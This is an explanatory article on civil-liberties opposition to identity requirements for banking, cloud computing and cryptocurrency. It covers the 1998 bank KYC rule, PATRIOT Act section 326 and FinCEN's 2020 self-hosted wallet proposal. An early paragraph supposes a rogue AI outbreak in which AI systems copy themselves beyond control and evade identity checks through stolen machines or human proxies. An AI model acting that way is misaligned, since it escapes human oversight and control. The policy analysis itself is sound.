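# Civil-liberties opposition to identity requirements for computing and payments

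## Identity requirements, their opponents and the law they argue from

An identity requirement is a legal duty to establish who a customer or operator is before providing a service. American banks have kept identity records under federal law since the early 1970s. In 1998 bank regulators proposed a much broader rule, which they dropped after public protest. Since then governments have tried to place similar duties on firms that move cryptocurrency, rent out computers or run websites. The newest proposals concern the people behind AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing, buying or running programs with little human direction. Privacy groups have opposed nearly all of these measures.

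The same dispute would return in a harsher form after a rogue AI outbreak, an event in which AI systems run and copy themselves outside anyone's control. Such systems would need computing power and money to pay for more of it. Companies supply most of both. Cloud providers rent out processing, storage and networks, while banks and cryptocurrency exchanges hold and move funds. A government can serve court orders on these companies, though not on a runaway program, and it could forbid them to deal with anyone who has not proved who they are. Such a rule might fail, since an AI system could use stolen machines or a willing person's name. Governments would probably try it anyway, because banks already have to follow a similar rule and officials know how to administer it.

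### How a KYC check works

"Know your customer" (KYC) checks are those a business uses to verify a customer's identity and judge the risk the customer poses. For American banks, the core of these checks is based on section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, according to omb.report, a site that republishes federal paperwork filings. Each bank must write and follow a customer identification program, a procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping identity data.

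*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, street address and identification number before opening an account. Americans must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners may give a passport number instead. The bank must verify these details within a reasonable time. It can look at a driver's licence or passport, or use a method that doesn't need documents, such as comparing the customer's answers with a credit bureau's file. The bank needs a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, which is much less than certainty. It must also compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists.

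The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes, so if a customer keeps an account for thirty years, the bank holds the details for thirty-five. The bank's written procedure must cover when to refuse or close an account if verification fails, and when to file a suspicious activity report with the government. Under the bank rules in the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, banks also build a risk profile of the customer and monitor transactions for anything suspicious once the account is open.

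Much of the law distinguishes between a duty to collect and keep data and a duty to report it. The Code of Federal Regulations (*31 CFR Part 1020*) puts the two in separate subparts. Records stay with the bank until an official obtains them through a subpoena or some other legal process, usually with a particular suspect in mind, whereas reports go to the government automatically, with no suspect named and no judge involved. In computing, a recordkeeping rule might require a cloud provider to keep a copy of each customer's passport, while a reporting rule might require it to notify an agency whenever someone rents a large number of AI chips.

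### Who objects, and who pays them

Civil-liberties groups speak for the people who have to identify themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990, litigates and lobbies on digital rights. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, an EFF analyst said the group had more than 30,000 dues-paying members and got less than five percent of its funding from corporations. The much larger American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is funded by dues, gifts and foundation grants. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and litigation group in Washington, relies on foundations, individual donors and money left over from class-action settlements. Fight for the Future runs mass online campaigns and is funded by small donations and grants.

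Two other groups in this camp have closer ties to industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) gets a substantial part of its budget from technology companies. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has such companies as members, alongside human-rights groups, investors and academics, and the companies' fees pay for much of its work. This does not make either group's arguments wrong, but when CDT or GNI opposes a duty on cloud providers, some of its funders are firms that would bear the cost. EFF depends far less on such funding.

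Two cryptocurrency advocacy groups, Coin Center and the DeFi Education Fund, make serious constitutional arguments about privacy, but their donors also profit when people can hold and move cryptocurrency without going through a supervised company. Coin Center, a policy group founded in 2014, raises its money from cryptocurrency businesses and individual donors. The DeFi Education Fund began in 2021 with tokens that users of Uniswap, an exchange run largely by software, voted to give it.

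Trade associations collect dues from the regulated firms and mostly want lower costs and less liability. A regulator can often satisfy them with an exemption or a longer deadline, and a coalition that depends on them may then lose its best-connected members.

The three interests opposed to identity requirements were already present, though without cryptocurrency, in the first major lawsuit over bank records. The California Bankers Association, which had 158 member banks, sued over the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 alongside the ACLU. The bankers complained chiefly that record-keeping was an unreasonable burden, though they also raised their customers' privacy. The ACLU, suing partly as a bank customer, argued that its bank records could reveal its members and contributors. The Supreme Court gave the cost argument little weight. The only figures before it showed that Bank of America had spent $392,000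 on copying records in 1971 and had a net income above $178 million.

### Records in a company's hands

That lawsuit became *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), which the government won six to three. Treasury regulations under the Act required banks to record the identity and taxpayer number of anyone opening an account after June 1972, copy most checks above $100, and report cash transactions above $10,000. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court answered that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions, so it seizes nothing by keeping a copy. The Court added that officials could see the copy only through existing legal process.

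The majority ruled narrowly on reporting. It upheld the $10,000 rule against the banks' challenge but did not decide the depositors' challenge, because none of them had claimed to make a transaction the rule covered. It called the ACLU's claim about its members premature, since no official had yet asked for the records. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, added that "a significant extension" of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because financial transactions reveal a person's "activities, associations, and beliefs". Without these two justices the majority would have had only four votes, so their concurrence is the part of the decision most useful to opponents of a new reporting duty, even though their side lost the case.

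Two years later, Powell himself wrote the opinion that did them more damage, in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia had subpoenaed two banks where Mitch Miller held accounts, and the banks complied without telling him. Seven justices held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Powell marked a limit to it in a footnote, noting that Miller had made no First Amendment claim and that the subpoenas were narrow, unlike a wide-ranging inquiry into personal affairs.

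A federal appeals court has applied the third-party doctrine to cryptocurrency records. In 2016 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued a "John Doe" summons to the exchange Coinbase. With a court's approval, such a summons lets the agency seek records about taxpayers it cannot yet name, according to the court papers in *Harper v Werfel* (2025). James Harper, a Coinbase customer, sued after the IRS sent him a warning letter in 2019. The appeals court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in information he had voluntarily shared with the exchange, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a publication of the American Bankers Association. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on June 30, 2025, as Law360's *James Harper, Petitioner v. Michael Faulkender* (2025) records. The refusal leaves the ruling standing but sets no national precedent.

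Civil-liberties groups have had more success with phone location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a person's phone-location records from a wireless carrier, so they normally need a warrant. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the principle to two hours of location data stored by Google. Justice Elena Kagan gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine: location data reveals far more than bank slips do, and people do not "share" it in any ordinary sense when they use a phone. EFF and the ACLU filed a joint brief on the winning side, according to EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026).

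Commentators differ on how much of the older doctrine is left. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as a sharp limit on it. A privacy-law casebook author, writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), thinks the Court is close to abandoning it. He also notes that Kagan's reasoning sits awkwardly with the fact that bank accounts were indispensable to daily life in 1976 too. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for other reasons, asked whether most Americans really expect no privacy in records their banks hold.

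This optimism looks premature for identity requirements. The majority in *Chatrie* contrasted location data with bank records and left *Miller* in place. A KYC check also gathers little information compared with a log of someone's movements. In cloud computing, the majority's reasoning probably protects a customer's stored files but not their account details. Kagan likened location history to emails and documents that users regard as their own even on Google's servers, and stored files fit that description well. The name and payment card on the account look much more like the deposit slips in *Miller*.

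Kagan noted that officers may still search without a warrant when an emergency makes that objectively reasonable. In an outbreak, that exception could cover an urgent demand for one provider's logs. It does not easily justify a permanent duty to identify every customer, which would have to rest on the 1974 reasoning instead.

### Anonymity, association and code

The Fourth Amendment gives the groups little help with bank records, so they rely on the First, which protects speech and, as the Court reads it, association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state had demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the leading Black civil-rights organisation. The Court unanimously blocked the demand, citing evidence that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down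 Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature as applied to a woman fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Neither case involved a purchase, and both give a much stronger claim to someone who rents a server to publish a dissident newspaper than to someone who rents one to process payroll.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the most useful of the association cases, because the state wanted data in bulk and promised to keep it confidential. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (Howe, 2021) reports the six-to-three decision against the state and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's warning in dissent that other disclosure rules might now be in danger. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny". According to Middle Tennessee State University's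 First Amendment site, Chief Justice John Roberts required the state to tailor its rule narrowly to its purpose, and thought California mostly wanted administrative ease. Some 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state used donor lists in only a handful of investigations.

Even after *Bonta*, charities had to send the same donor schedule to the IRS, as Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules for Charities* points out. The case also concerned donors to causes, whose link to association is plain, so opponents of a cloud or wallet rule would first have to persuade a judge that identifying people who rent compute or hold money burdens association in a comparable way. Nor does the Court always protect anonymity online. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld age checks for pornography sites.

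Cryptocurrency advocates and EFF also argue that publishing software is speech, an argument that comes from *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but federal export rules required him to get a licence first. With EFF's backing, he won in the trial court and then, in 1999, before a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel held that source code, the text programmers write and read, is expression, and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Later courts have accepted that source code can be speech. That protects someone who publishes a wallet program far better than it protects a company that holds customers' money or runs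 their computers for a fee.

### The objections that recur

The broadest complaint is that identity requirements search everyone to find a few. Banks, for example, collect details from customers who are not suspected of anything. In *Shultz* Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, estimated that banks would have to photocopy at least 20 billion checks. The majority was not persuaded, and it is a stretch to call a four-item identity form a "search". The complaint is stronger when the data is more detailed or when records must be reported as well as kept. *Bonta* comes closest to a judicial endorsement, because the Court rejected California's rule partly on the ground that the state collected information from far more charities than it investigated.

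Stored identity data also gets stolen or leaked. California had accidentally published confidential donor information on its website, and CEI's *Supreme Court Ruling in California Donor Disclosure Case Protects Right of Association*, a statement from a free-market think tank, cited the lapse as proof of the danger. In a larger case in 2017, intruders at the credit bureau Equifax took the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of roughly 147 million people. Those are the four items a bank must collect from an American, and the bank may verify them against a credit bureau's files, among other sources. A leak therefore exposes the people in the file and gives impostors the right answers for the next identity check.

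Exclusion is harder to measure. The Code of Federal Regulations allows banks to accept customers who lack photo identification or a fixed address, and those without an address may give that of a relative or other contact. Still, an American must have a taxpayer number or have applied for one to open an account, and a bank may find it cheaper to refuse a customer it doubts than to inquire further. For people with enemies, the problem is the record itself. An activist or someone hiding from a violent partner may have valid papers but good reason not to leave copies with a dozen companies. The members in *NAACP v. Alabama* were in that position, which is why civil-liberties groups cite the case so often.

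Another objection is that identity records can be reused for purposes beyond the one given to customers. Congress justified the 1970 Act by its usefulness in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, while the notice that banks may now show new customers refers to terrorism and money laundering. The early regulations let the Treasury pass reports to any other federal agency that asked in writing and named the investigation, so there was some control, but it lay with officials rather than judges. Guariglia argues that AI has removed an older and more practical safeguard, the labour of watching people. Software can now combine scattered records to reveal intimate details of someone's politics, religion or health, with little effort and no prior suspicion. His testimony was about government surveillance in general, but it is directly relevant to files that firms must keep for years after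 a customer has left. Defenders of identity requirements can reply that Congress may forbid such reuse by statute. EFF has asked Congress to pass a bill that would do so for data that agencies buy from brokers. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, and EFF was still urging Congress to enact it in June 2026.

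## The bank identification rule defeated in 1999 and enacted after September 2001

Opponents of a proposed bank rule raised nearly all of these objections in the winter of 1998–99, and the regulators withdrew the rule. Less than three years later, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress ordered banks to identify their customers. The customer-identification section of the 2001 law revived only one of the five duties the regulators had proposed.

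### What the 1998 proposal required

On December 7, 1998, the Federal Reserve and three other bank regulators published almost identical drafts of a "Know Your Customer" rule. Each bank would have had until April 1, 2000 to adopt a written program approved by its directors. The version from the Federal Reserve (1998) would have required a bank to identify its customers, find out where their money came from, determine which transactions were normal for them, watch for departures, and report the suspicious ones.

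Identification would have worked much as it does now. The bank might call the customer back to check the phone number, and would turn away anyone who refused to answer. The rule went further in asking where the customer's money came from. For someone whose only income was a salary paid into the account, the bank could record payroll as the source of funds and expect payments for ordinary living expenses. A rich customer with deposits from several places would face more questions. After watching an account for a while, the bank should have been able to predict "with relative certainty" what kinds of transaction to expect. It could sort accounts into classes, set limits for each class and examine only the transactions outside them, though for wealthy private-banking clients it might have to review nearly everything. Regulators could demand the supporting file within 48 hours.

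The Federal Reserve considered the proposed requirements modest. It estimated ten to thirty hours of work per bank, mostly to write down existing practice, and argued that a uniform rule would help banks whose customers wanted to know why other banks didn't ask the same questions. Officials had some reason to expect little resistance. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001), a history for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bill earlier in 1998 ordering the Treasury to write such rules. Officials did foresee the privacy objection that defeated the proposal. Their notice invited comment on whether the benefits outweighed the "actual or perceived invasion of personal privacy", and on whether to exempt small accounts.

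### A quarter of a million comments

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the four regulators, received 254,394 comments, and only 105 favoured the rule, according to its withdrawal notice, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). Most comments came from private citizens who called the proposal an invasion of privacy. They also doubted the agency's legal authority, expected banks to pass on the cost, and thought the rule would not stop money launderers. All the banks and trade groups that commented opposed it too. The FDIC listed cost first among their concerns, especially for small banks. They also raised customers' privacy, the risk of losing business to financial firms outside the rule, and the need to divert staff from preparing computers for the year 2000.

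The total overstates how many people wrote their own letters. The Libertarian Party, a small party hostile to most regulation, had built a website that sent messages to the FDIC's inbox. According to American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From Failed Laundering Rule*, a party spokesman claimed that the site produced 71 percent of the letters, some 180,000, and said openly that the senders were potential donors. The Federal Reserve (1999) counted far fewer comments, just over 17,000, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, just over 16,000. Still, Jordon (1999), in the *Omaha World-Herald* article *Bank Rule Plan Raises Privacy Flag How To Be Heard*, reported that the proposal had drawn more than forty times as many comments as any other banking rule. At that ratio, the OCC's comments alone would have set a record.

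The opposition was also unusually broad. In a press release, the ACLU (1999) listed among the critics Consumers Union and two conservative groups, the Free Congress Foundation and the Eagle Forum. EFF's index page *Privacy* (2003) records that EFF filed comments warning that the rule would turn banks into an extension of law enforcement. Members of both parties attacked the rule at a hearing on March 4, 1999, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *"Know Your Customer" Rules* (2000). George Gekas, the Republican chairman, had heard about it from a talk-radio host while driving around his Pennsylvania district. William Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that banks already had to report suspicious activity that came to their attention, whereas the new rule would make them profile millions of innocent people to find it.

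The Senate took up the matter the next day. Phil Gramm and Wayne Allard, both Republicans, had offered an amendment that would have killed the four drafts and forbidden any "substantially similar" regulation (Congressional Record, 1999). Senators backed it 88 to 0, but Democrats blocked a vote on adopting it, so it never became law, according to a news story reposted as the Media Awareness Project's *Senate Vote Directs Regulators To Drop Proposed Banking*. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who investigated money laundering, sided with the majority but did not want to rule out a better draft. In a statement in the Congressional Record (1999), he said a bank should identify a stranger who asks it to wire a million dollars in small bills abroad before moving any money, but should leave alone a longtime customer who puts $3,000 into a modest savings account. He proposed a minimum threshold and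 a ban on using the data for marketing.

With almost no public support and the Senate opposed, the regulators withdrew the rule on March 23 rather than redraft it. Their joint statement, published by the OCC (1999), cited privacy and the burden on banks, and reaffirmed their support for the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The OCC's own notice, *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999), added that most national banks already had procedures for identifying customers and detecting illegal conduct. The practice therefore continued without a published rule.

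ACLU lobbyist Gregory Nojeim had warned in the press release that dropping the new rule while leaving the old laws alone would be "a cruel hoax". He told the House hearing that banks had filed a reported 233,000 suspicious activity reports from 1996 to 1998, and that 59 law-enforcement agencies could read them without a court order. After the withdrawal, the ACLU campaigned to repeal the Bank Secrecy Act but lost the support of its allies in the industry. American Banker reported that a lawyer for the American Bankers Association called the ACLU's website "overly simplistic" and defended getting to know one's customers. Congress passed no legislation, and the regulators kept the powers they had relied on in 1998.

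### Five weeks in autumn 2001

The Bush administration presented its anti-terrorism bill on September 19, 2001, and Congress passed the final version five weeks later, according to the ACLU's *Surveillance Powers* (2001). President Bush signed it on October 26 as the USA PATRIOT Act.

Civil-liberties groups quickly organised and issued a ten-point joint statement, In Defense of Freedom (2001). The signatories called for calm deliberation, opposed singling people out by race or religion, defended peaceful dissent, and warned against assuming that anything labelled anti-terrorist would improve security. More than 150 organisations, 300 law professors and 40 computer scientists endorsed it. None of the ten points concerned money or identification, and the coalition took no position on particular bills, as SourceWatch's *In Defense of Freedom Coalition* records. That neutrality probably helped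 it attract signatures, but it left members to contest specific clauses on their own.

The ACLU did most of that fighting. Its *Letter to the Senate Urging Rejection on the Final Version* (2001), dated October 23, listed ten of the bill's most troubling measures. Indefinite detention of non-citizens came first, followed by weaker judicial control of wiretaps and then by secret searches. Two of the ten concerned official access to financial records, and none concerned customer identification. Nojeim, who had testified against the 1998 rule, was one of the letter's two signers. EFF concentrated on surveillance and online activity and, according to its newsletter (EFF, 2001), released its analysis only after Bush had signed the bill.

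A week earlier, the ACLU's *Letter to the House Urging Opposition to the Financial Anti-Terrorism Act* (2001) had attacked a separate money-laundering bill at length. The ACLU's *How the Anti-Terrorism Bill Puts Financial Privacy at Risk* (2001), a fact sheet on Title III, the money-laundering part of the PATRIOT Act, objected to two sections. Section 351 widened banks' immunity from lawsuits when they report customers. Section 358 gave the CIA those reports and let agencies obtain credit files without telling the person or asking a judge. Neither document mentions a duty to identify customers, so the ACLU contested the government's access to financial information but not the collection of names and addresses.

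Those priorities are easy to defend, since imprisoning people without trial is far worse than requiring them to identify themselves at a bank. Identification had also been the least unpopular part of the 1998 rule. Ed Bryant, a Republican who opposed the rule, told the 1999 hearing that knowing customers' names and addresses was "a good business practice". Opponents had been angry about dossiers and questions about the source of people's money.

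The opponents had also lost their most effective tactic, which in 1999 had been to send large numbers of emails during a 90-day comment period. In 2001, the ACLU complained that senators had not had a chance to read the bill, and Senate offices were closed. More effort against the identification clause would probably have changed little. According to the ACLU (2001), an early version of the Act had already passed the Senate by 96 votes to 1.

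### Section 326 beside the 1998 text

Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The Treasury and the bank regulators set these standards in 2003 in the customer identification program rules, which American banks still follow. Other sections of the Act and a 2016 Treasury rule brought back more of the 1998 proposal.

| Duty | 1998 proposal | Section 326 and the 2003 bank rules | Return by another route |
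|---|---|---|---|
| Identify new customers | Yes, by methods each bank chose | Yes, with four compulsory items of data | None needed |
| Identify existing customers | Only if the bank had cause to doubt what it knew | Only if they open a new account and the bank does not already know them | None |
| Identify the people behind an account | Yes, including some trust beneficiaries | Only in limited cases | 2016 rule, for owners of companies |
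| Learn the source of funds | Yes, for every customer | No | Section 312 of the 2001 Act, for foreigners' private-banking accounts of $1 million or more |
| Work out normal transactions | Yes | No | 2016 rule, as a customer risk profile |
| Monitor for departures | Yes, in proportion to risk | No | 2016 rule |
| Report suspicious activity | Yes, as banks had done since 1996 | No change | None needed |
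| Give regulators the file on request | Within 48 hours | No | Section 319 of the 2001 Act, within 120 hours |
| Check names against terrorist lists | No | Yes | None needed |

Section 326 also covered more kinds of institutions than the 1998 drafts. The drafts applied to banks and savings associations, with credit unions to follow, while Section 326 also applied to securities brokers and mutual funds. That removed one of the bankers' main complaints, because their competitors now had to ask for identification too. The Federal Reserve had wanted banks to keep copies of customers' documents where the law allowed, but the 2003 rules let them keep a description instead.

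Section 326 did not include the profiling and monitoring that had caused the outcry. The Treasury made them explicit duties for banks in a 2016 rule, which took full effect in May 2018. No attack prompted the rule, which the Treasury had been working on since 2012, and it drew far less protest than there had been in 1999. The crisis of 2001 therefore explains the return of compulsory identification, but profiling and monitoring, which people had hated most, returned through slow, ordinary rulemaking.

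It is hard to tell how much the 1999 victory protected customers in the meantime. Levin said at the time that virtually all major institutions already had know-your-customer programs and that examiners routinely tested them. Nojeim disputed the regulators' claim that their rule would merely write down existing practice, saying that many of the voluntary programs involved no profiling and no questions about the source of funds. If he was right, customers of those banks gained some years of privacy.

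### Expiry dates and the review clause

The main concession in 2001 was to put expiry dates on some of the new surveillance powers. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said the four-year limit would be "crucial" in preventing abuse, according to AlterNet's *Behind the USA Patriot Act* (2001). Jim Dempsey of CDT pointed out that the power to conduct secret "sneak and peek" searches and the CIA's access to grand-jury information were permanent.

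The expiration dates applied to sections of Title II, the surveillance part of the USA PATRIOT Act, which were set to expire on December 31, 2005. Congress first postponed the deadline to March 10, 2006 (Congressional Research Service, *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, 2006). It then made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. Congress repeatedly renewed the other two, which covered roving wiretaps and orders for business records, until they lapsed in March 2020.

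Only two of the sixteen powers lapsed in more than eighteen years, so the deadlines did little to end them. They were more useful as occasions for bargaining. While the Justice Department pressed to make the provisions permanent, EFF explained them one at a time in its newsletter. In 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the government was using the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, an approaching expiry date helped reformers get a law ending that practice.

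Title III, which contained section 326, had no expiry date. Section 303 provided that the whole title would end, on or after October 1, 2004, if Congress passed a joint resolution to that effect. Unlike a power with an expiry date, the title would stay in force if Congress did nothing. A joint resolution, like an ordinary repeal, needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so the clause added little beyond a faster procedure. Congress never passed the resolution. In December 2004, eleven weeks after the October date, it repealed section 303 in an intelligence-reform law, and the identification duty continued without a further vote.

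## Rules for self-hosted cryptocurrency wallets, 2020 to 2026

The identification duty that became permanent in 2004 applies to institutions, so it doesn't cover people who hold money without using one, as cash users always have and cryptocurrency users have since Bitcoin began in 2009. The US Treasury and the European Union have both tried to narrow this gap by placing duties on companies that do business with these people.

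### How a self-hosted wallet works

Bitcoin and similar currencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. The ledger lists addresses, which resemble account numbers without names. The owner of an address spends the money there by signing an instruction with a private key, a long secret number. The computers check the signature and add the payment to the ledger. They don't check the signer's identity, so whoever has the key controls the money.

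Many people let an exchange keep their keys. The exchange then provides a "hosted" wallet and has to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, much as a bank does. With a self-hosted wallet, the owner keeps the key, usually in a phone app or a small device. The wallet can even be a slip of paper, as NCLA (2021), a legal group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies, told the Treasury. The company that wrote the app normally never has the key, so it can't stop a payment, and it may not know who its users are. Some of those users may be programs, which can hold a key as easily as people can.

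A government that wants to identify the users of self-hosted wallets therefore has few ways to do it. It could try to control wallet software, or it could require exchanges to collect names, since they handle transfers to and from these wallets. The US Treasury chose the second approach in 2020.

### The December 2020 proposal

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, filed its proposal on December 18, 2020, a month before President Trump's first term ended. *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) would have applied to banks and "money services businesses", a category that includes cryptocurrency exchanges. If a customer transferred more than $3,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet, the firm would have had to verify the customer's identity and record the transaction.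 If such transfers totaled more than $10,000 within 24 hours, the firm would also have had to send FinCEN a report. Both the record and the report would have had to include the other party's name and physical address. Transfers between two hosted wallets would have been exempt, unless a firm in Burma, Iran or North Korea hosted one of them.

FinCEN described the report as the cryptocurrency version of the one banks already file on cash transactions above $10,000. The agency had some evidence of a problem, because in 2017 and 2018 it had seen at least seventeen transactions above that amount between American institutions and self-hosted wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that steals for North Korea.

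FinCEN's broader estimate of crime was much weaker. An industry firm had estimated that illicit activity made up about 1 percent of cryptocurrency transactions in 2019, or $10 billion. FinCEN replied that in 2019 it had received reports of $119 billion in suspicious activity, equivalent to 11.9 percent of the market. But it acknowledged in a footnote that a "significant majority" of the $119 billion concerned activity before 2019, so it had divided several years of suspicious activity by one year of transactions. In another footnote, it acknowledged that suspicious activity is not necessarily criminal.

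The public had until January 4 to comment. FinCEN argued that it could have skipped public comment because the rule involved foreign affairs and because delay would encourage criminals to move their money out of reach. It also cited its earlier meetings with the cryptocurrency industry.

### A $12,000 withdrawal

Suppose a customer of an American exchange sends $12,000 in bitcoin to a friend's self-hosted wallet. Because the amount is above $3,000, the exchange would have had to verify the customer's identity and obtain the friend's name and home address before releasing the money. It would have kept these with the amount, the time, the dollar value and the customer's instructions, in files searchable by either person's name. It would not have had to check that the friend's details were true unless its own risk procedures required it.

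The amount is also above $10,000, so the exchange would have had 15 days to send a report. FinCEN's second notice, *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021), listed the report's contents. The report would have included the friend's name, home address and wallet address, as well as the transaction hash, a code that identifies the payment on the public ledger.

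An official with that report could look up the friend's wallet address on a free website and see every payment to or from it, before and after the $12,000. If the friend had once given $50 to a political group that publishes its donation address, the official would see that too, although $50 is far below both thresholds. The friend would not be the exchange's customer and might not know the report existed.

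Careful users can limit this exposure. Many wallets create a new address for each incoming payment, so the official would at first see only the $12,000. But if the friend later spent that money together with other coins, the ledger would show several addresses paying in the same transaction, and investigators could infer that one person owned them all. A few currencies, such as Monero, hide these details from the public altogether.

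Officials learn much less from a $12,000 cash withdrawal. The bank reports that its customer took the money, but they don't learn who received it or what else that person bought. If the bitcoin payment had been $6,000, and the only one that day, the exchange would have kept the same record but sent no report. Customers who split a payment to stay under $10,000 would have broken the law, as they already do with cash.

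### What the groups told FinCEN

EFF's filing centred on this feature of the ledger. EFF argued that the rule would give the government far more data than its thresholds suggested, because a name attached to one address could expose a whole history of payments. It added that FinCEN had already failed to protect its files, thousands of which had leaked to the press, and that hackers had just broken into several federal agencies. It also described protesters in Hong Kong, Belarus and Nigeria who had used cash or cryptocurrency to avoid surveillance. In an earlier post, EFF had defended cryptocurrency on the ground that payment companies cut off lawful customers such as adult booksellers.

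EFF's constitutional argument relied on Justice Powell's 1974 concurrence and on the recent location-data rulings. EFF wrote that *Miller* had upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, but *Miller* concerned records that agents had obtained by subpoena. The Supreme Court had considered the reporting requirements in *Shultz* and left the depositors' challenge to them undecided, so customers had more room to object to automatic reports than EFF suggested.

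In its *Comments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2020), Coin Center first objected to the timetable. The comment period had only eight working days, including Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve, while agencies allow about 49 days on average. Coin Center rejected FinCEN's reasons for the short period. It argued that private meetings with companies could not replace public comment, because many more people use cryptocurrency than work in the industry. It accepted that an agency might keep a rule secret to avoid tipping off criminals, but FinCEN had already announced this one, so another 15 days would make no difference. Coin Center thought the real reason was that the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, wanted the rule finished before he left office on January 20.

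The Blockchain Association (2021), a trade group for cryptocurrency companies, similarly argued that federal law required a meaningful comment period wherever one was feasible, and that FinCEN had shown this was feasible by allowing a short comment period.

Coin Center's third filing, *Further Supplemental Comments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (March 2021), said that an exchange has no reliable way to learn the name and home address of someone who isn't its customer. Sometimes no person receives the money, because it goes to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. The filing also noted that $10,000 in 1970, when Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, was worth $67,418 in 2021 dollars, so the $10,000 reporting threshold now covered much smaller purchases, such as a used truck.

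Unlike EFF, Coin Center offered a fallback. If FinCEN insisted on a report, Coin Center suggested adding the words "or CVC" (convertible virtual currency, FinCEN's term for cryptocurrency) to a few lines of the existing cash form. Officials would then learn that a named customer had moved more than $10,000 out of the exchange, but not the recipient's name, the wallet address or the transaction hash. This was a concession, since Coin Center considered even the cash reports unconstitutional. The proposal also weakened FinCEN's claim that it only wanted to treat cryptocurrency like cash, because adding cryptocurrency to the cash form would have achieved that.

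### Why the rule never took effect

FinCEN received 7,506 comments before January 8, far fewer than the bank rule drew in 1999. They were also less one-sided. FinCEN said many commenters supported treating cash and cryptocurrency similarly, whereas almost nobody had written in favour of the bank rule.

On January 14, 2021, six days before the inauguration, FinCEN reopened the comment period. It allowed 15 more days for comments on the basic $10,000 report, and 45 more on the $3,000 records and the duty to identify the other party. Fight for the Future's *FinCEN caves to public pressure, extends the comment period* (2021) credited bad publicity and the thousands of comments. FinCEN acknowledged "various issues identified in comments" on the parts that got 45 days. It also had a legal reason to reopen the period, because Congress had widened the definition of "monetary instruments" in the Bank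 Secrecy Act on January 1 and FinCEN wanted to rely on the new wording.

Either way, Mnuchin could no longer finish the rule himself. Later in January FinCEN extended the deadline for all comments to March 29. The Biden administration did not act on the proposal for three years. According to Unchained's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Proposed Reporting Requirements for Unhosted Wallets* (2024), the Treasury withdrew it on April 12, 2024. Few people noticed the withdrawal until the Department of the Treasury's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2024) appeared on August 16, which may be why CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024) dates it August 19. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* lists the rulemaking as withdrawn, with no final rule in force.

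CoinDesk attributes the victory to the 15-day extension, which pushed the decision past the inauguration. That seems right but incomplete. Mnuchin missed his deadline because of objections to the procedure, and the change of administration removed the rule's sponsor. Neither explains why Biden's Treasury did not take up the proposal, since it had no general objection to such measures. In October 2023, FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* called for records and reports on transactions involving mixers.

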